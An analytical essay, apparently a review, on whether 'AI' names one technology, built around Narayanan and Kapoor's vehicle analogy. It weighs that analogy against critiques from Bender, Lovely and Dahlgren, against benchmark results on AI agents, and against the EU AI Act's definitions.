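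Wood and colleagues want to show that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Cheongeom's makers advertise that it was trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills people. That objection wouldn't apply to GAMECHANGER. Maintenance software has too little data on the most important failures, because when an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its data is often lost too.

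They recommend that people avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible and name the system they mean, along with its particular benefits and risks. But their examples suggest that naming the type of system isn't always enough, because the risks also depend on how people use it. They have few worries about GAMECHANGER, which uses a language model mainly to find documents, but serious worries about office tools that use much the same technology to write.

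Describing a system in plain terms can also mislead. Israel has defended its use of Gospel, a companion to Lavender that recommends buildings and other infrastructure as targets, by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet, though a company selling such a system would call it AI.

Wood and colleagues borrow a comparison from the military analyst Paul Scharre, who says AI is "not a discrete technology, like railroads or airplanes" and likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. The comparison supports their recommendation, but it fits poorly with the vehicle analogy, because the same type of engine can power many kinds of vehicle.

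### Bender's stronger claim

Bender holds that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. "Vehicle" is a broad word, but all vehicles carry people or things from one place to another, and people in the imagined world could easily tell a vehicle from a chair. On Bender's view, "AI" lacks even that much unity. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) separates two faults that the word might have. People may use it for different things at different times, or there may be no agreed test for what counts as AI. The vehicle analogy illustrates only the first fault, so if Bender is right, it understates the problem with the word.

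Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can be roughly defined, and their book offers three questions to ask about a system. Would a person need creative effort or training to do the task? Did the system's behavior emerge from examples or a search, or did a developer specify it directly in code? Does the system make decisions with some autonomy and adapt to its surroundings? Bender reports a reply from Ali Alkhatib, who thinks technical tests like these miss the point. He defines AI as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals toward centralized power.

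Bender sees grouping the technologies together as part of the sales pitch. If a single system could fold proteins, play chess, translate and answer any question, it would seem able to learn anything. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, though general-purpose models are an obvious problem for that claim.

Bender thinks chatbots do the most to make the sales pitch for AI convincing. We understand a sentence by imagining what its author was trying to say, and we do this by reflex even when a machine produced it. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered the effect in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that turned its users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender calls this a "parlor trick" and argues that the label "AI" lets salespeople use its effect to sell products that have nothing to do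 with language.

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that bad products benefit from the reputation of famous ones, but they think the famous ones deserve that reputation. They consider the progress of generative AI real, describe themselves as enthusiastic users, and write that chatbots can form "internal representations of the world" during training. Bender maintains that language models only manipulate the forms of language. The models' achievements since 2024 fit the book's view much better than hers. But her explanation of the sales pitch still holds, because a hiring tool benefits from its association with chatbots whether or not their abilities are real.

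In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, though they admit the results can be long and a little clunky. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the shorter terms "predictive AI" and "generative AI", which keep the word "AI" that Bender and Inie put in quotation marks.

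## Objections: whether AI is now one technology and whether a general word does harm

Dahlgren quotes the vehicles passage because she wants more specific terms, but she objects that one system can belong to several kinds of AI at once and that people need a general word anyway. Two other objections apply to the analogy only indirectly. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who doesn't mention vehicles, argues that "AI" has become a coherent subject because a single method now drives nearly all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also later wrote a long essay about "AI" in general, which looks odd given their claim that the word covers so many different things.

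### A shared engine

Lovely argues in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, that AI has become a coherent subject. Since about 2012, he writes, deep learning has driven progress in nearly every domain, giving AI a "shared engine". He grants that companies use the term to make low-tech software sound advanced.

Deep learning is a way of producing software without writing its rules. It uses a neural network, made of layers of simple calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. To train a network to tell dogs from cats, developers show it a picture and compare its answer with the right one. They then work out how much each weight contributed to the error and change every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a huge number of pictures. Much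 the same procedure, using recordings and transcripts, produces a network that turns speech into text.

The ingredients are also the same: data, computing power and better algorithms. Lovely dates the era from AlexNet, a network that three researchers trained on two graphics cards. In 2012 it easily beat older methods in an image-recognition competition. He reports that the computing power used to train leading models has since grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

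If Lovely is right, the rocket's new engine does fit into cars, and the people who call the vehicle dealer have a better case than the book allows. He has some evidence that progress in AI spreads this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR began with mostly software tasks, then examined nine other benchmarks, including mathematics, autonomous driving and operating a computer by looking at the screen. Time horizons differed greatly between benchmarks, and models that could handle more than an hour's worth of coding struggled with more than a few minutes of work on a screen. But the time horizon was growing exponentially on every benchmark, and on most it doubled every two to six months.

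One reply is that AI systems can share components and still be different technologies. Kerry and Mishra accept that neural networks in different fields share basic building blocks, but deny that language models are therefore responsible for progress in vision, robotics or health care. When they wrote in 2025, most systems for autonomous driving and medical imaging were specialized models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather and its AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and neither can perform the other's task.

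A better reply is that some of what people call AI doesn't use deep learning. Kapoor points out that predictive AI rests on decades-old tools, so a bank's loan software or a court's risk score may contain no neural network. Lovely has shown that deep learning is a coherent subject, but not that "AI" is one as banks, courts and salespeople use the word. He could answer that these products don't deserve the name, but that would help the public only if the sellers agreed. Lovely himself uses a narrower term when he wants to be exact. He gives up on "artificial general intelligence", which he thinks people have abused "past the point of usefulness", and coins "Obsoleting Machine" for a machine that could do any job from start to finish.

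A better model would not necessarily improve predictions about a person. In a competition to predict how children's lives would turn out, very different methods failed on the same families, probably because the data lacked the necessary information.

### One model, many jobs

Since 2024, one trained model has been able to do many jobs that used to need different software. This is a more serious problem for the analogy than a shared method, because systems can share a method and still be separate.

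*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and include game development, product design, architecture, data analysis and video. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

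Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, is better at coding, reasoning and vision.

The best score on the index thus rose more than sixfold in less than a year, which weakens step 2 of the argument, that the technologies differ in the ways that matter. One model can now attempt an engagement ring, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan, though the Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's three attempts would pass as finished work. One model's ability to attempt all three is hard to reconcile with Bender's claim that these are all separate systems. Someone who says in 2026 that "AI is getting better at design work" isn't necessarily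 confusing different technologies, the mistake the vehicle analogy describes.

However, the model relies on other software to do all this. In the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. In such a test, the model is more like a driver who can handle many vehicles than a vehicle that can make any journey. Kerry and Mishra likewise think that specialized AI often still works behind the chatbot. But they also give customer service as an example of a real merger, since chatbots there increasingly use generative models to classify requests, look things up and tailor the answers, which once took separate models.

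The abilities of a single model are also very uneven, so its performance in one job isn't a good guide to its performance in another. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. METR's time horizons, which had worked well for coding, fitted these results badly because projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. A client who sees the art and concludes that the same model can transcribe music is making the same mistake as the dealer's customers, even though only one model is involved.

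There is a similar gap in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the institute's general index of capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

For the book's argument, the most important limit of the Remote Labor Index is that Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, work that requires dealing with people, and work that nobody can evaluate without waiting. A forecast about a person is work of this last kind. If software predicts that an applicant will do well in a job, nobody can grade the prediction until she has done the job for a while. We would therefore learn very little about predictive AI even from a score of 100% on the index. The evidence undermines distinctions within generative AI, such as the one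 between a program that writes and a program that draws, much more than the contrast between ChatGPT and a bank's loan software.

### Chatbots also predict

The contrast between generative and predictive AI has a different weakness. Developers train a chatbot largely by having it predict the next word in existing text, so generative AI is also predictive in the mathematical sense. Dahlgren adds that many systems fall into several categories. Her example is Claude, which is both a language model and a "reinforcement learning agent", meaning a system that developers train by rewarding actions that turn out well.

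Her example doesn't count against the book, which never claims that those two categories exclude each other. The point about the next word is a weak objection, because the book sorts AI mainly by use. In their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they break down "the different applications of AI". The chapter guide from AI as Normal Technology describes predictive AI as a way to make consequential decisions in areas such as hiring, banking, insurance and education. That description doesn't cover a chatbot that predicts the next word of a limerick, because the chatbot isn't making a decision about anyone.

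A system can be both generative and predictive, because "generative" describes what it produces and "predictive" describes what somebody uses it for. For example, language models were used to predict people's education from essays they had written as children. *AI Snake Oil* also can't rely entirely on use to separate the two, since it lists "how they work" first among the ways ChatGPT differs from loan software.

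Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose language model a thousand résumés and asks it for the 20 applicants most likely to do well. The model writes a ranked list with a sentence explaining each choice. This is generative AI because the model produces text, but it is also predictive AI because the employer uses it to predict how well applicants will do.

Most of the book's objections to predictive AI also apply to a language model that screens job applicants. Applicants' futures are just as hard to predict as before, and applicants have good reason to learn which phrases the model rates highly. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that someone whom a hiring tool rejects may lose one job after another because the employers "are all using the same AI vendor". This problem may become more serious with language models, because a few companies supply the leading ones.

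The book's warning that "a good prediction is not a good decision" also applies to more powerful models, including language models. Vij's *Navigating the AI Hype* retells the case behind the warning, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, which suggested sending them home early. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A more powerful model could learn the same misleading pattern from the same records, and a language model could learn from a company's past promotions that its managers prefer people like themselves.

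The employer also has to worry about the faults of generative AI. The sentence giving reasons may be fluent but false, for example by listing a degree the applicant doesn't have. Kapoor's complaint about decades-old tools is the only familiar one that clearly doesn't apply.

The book's distinction still holds in this case, but both labels can apply to one product. The vehicle analogy helps less, because bikes and trucks are different objects that anyone who knows the words can tell apart. The employer may be using the same model, in the same window, to draft the company's letters, and its real success with letters makes it tempting to trust the ranking. The employer needs a habit of asking about each task separately, and knowing which kind of machine it is won't create that habit.

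### What a general word is good for

Dahlgren also objects that it's annoying to put a long description in front of "AI" in everyday conversation. She thinks people need some term for a machine's ability to simulate intelligent behavior, and that "artificial intelligence" is adequate.

Traffic law shows how useful a general word can be. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty of 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, so that one short rule covers trucks, buses and bicycles. It also defines narrower classes, such as motor vehicles and cycles, for rules that shouldn't apply to everything. (Driverless cars later made an amendment necessary, so even a sensible rule about all vehicles can depend on which vehicles its drafters had in mind.)

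The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar structure. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system with these features:

- Its designers intend it to operate with varying levels of autonomy.
- It may adapt after deployment, though it doesn't have to.
- It pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
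- Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The definition deliberately covers predictive and generative AI together, and the Act treats uses differently according to their risk. It bans a few, such as using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It puts strict duties on high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. A company that offers a chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and an ordinary spam filter faces almost no requirements. The employer's résumé screener would count as high-risk because of what it does, even though it runs on a chatbot's model.

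However, legislators didn't think sorting by use was enough. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but the final law does, because a model with thousands of possible uses doesn't belong in any one risk class.

The vehicles passage is consistent with all of this. The people in its imagined world have trouble because they lack more specific words than "vehicle". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use "AI" throughout their book, including on the cover. Dahlgren's objection works better against Wood and colleagues, who want people to avoid the word as far as possible.

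Still, "AI" may be more harmful than "vehicle", since it has the unearned authority that Boulter finds in plastic words. The Consumer Federation of America accepts that technologies from the iPhone's fingerprint reader to emotion-recognition software have things in common, such as collecting data, some sort of training, and an output. But it proposes "automated systems" as the general term, because it regards "AI" as a marketing term that implies superior intelligence.

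Replacing "AI" with "automated systems" would remove the flattery but not the confusion, because the new term is broader and also covers elevators and thermostats. Two people could argue about whether automated systems are fair while one is thinking of fingerprint readers and the other of hiring tools.

### The authors' own claims about "AI"

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the book that there is "almost nothing one can say in one breath" about all types of AI (p. 13, quoted by Vij). In April 2025, seven months after the book came out, they published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay compares AI to electricity and argues that AI's effects on society will be profound but gradual. A reader could fairly ask whether that argument is itself a general claim about all types of AI.

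In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, by then named AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay of the same name. It explains that the essay's argument applies to "the whole umbrella of technologies" that people call AI, not just language models, and to similar technologies that nobody calls AI.

The argument is that after researchers develop a new capability, companies have to turn it into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy the technology, so society has many chances to shape them, and faster research doesn't remove these delays. The guide calls this "a very weak claim" and says it strikes many readers as almost tautological. A claim that weak can be true of a very mixed group. Bikes and rockets have little in common, but somebody has to build, buy and learn to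 operate each before it changes anything. The book also said "almost nothing" rather than "nothing", so there is no contradiction.

The evidence is narrower than the claim, though. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals who create simple apps. The guide's evidence that adoption is slow includes the fact that, almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. We can infer little from this about COMPAS, which courts were using years before ChatGPT existed. The general thesis may well hold for risk scores too, but evidence about chatbots doesn't establish that.

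Elsewhere in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the lesson of the vehicle analogy well. They point out that when an American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors use AI, the figure included software for transcribing dictated notes, so it does not show that machines are taking over diagnosis. Only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

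The legal scholar Paul Ohm discusses the book, the essay and the guide together in a June 2026 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. He calls *AI Snake Oil* "two books in one" and says the title fits only one of them, the exposé of predictive tools sold to courts, employers and universities. The other is "surprisingly bullish" about language models. Ohm suspects that the publisher's marketers chose the title. His complaint is a good one by the book's own standard, because attaching "snake oil" to "AI" encourages people to hold the failures of hiring software against chatbots, unless they read the subtitle, which promises to explain the difference.

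Ohm much prefers the phrase "AI as Normal Technology", partly because it "can contain multitudes". But when he explains the phrase, he asks how the authors can call *generative* AI normal and describes their stages of adoption in terms of generative AI, although the guide says that the argument covers all kinds of AI. He took "AI" to mean generative AI, the kind in the news, even though he had just praised the book for separating the two kinds.
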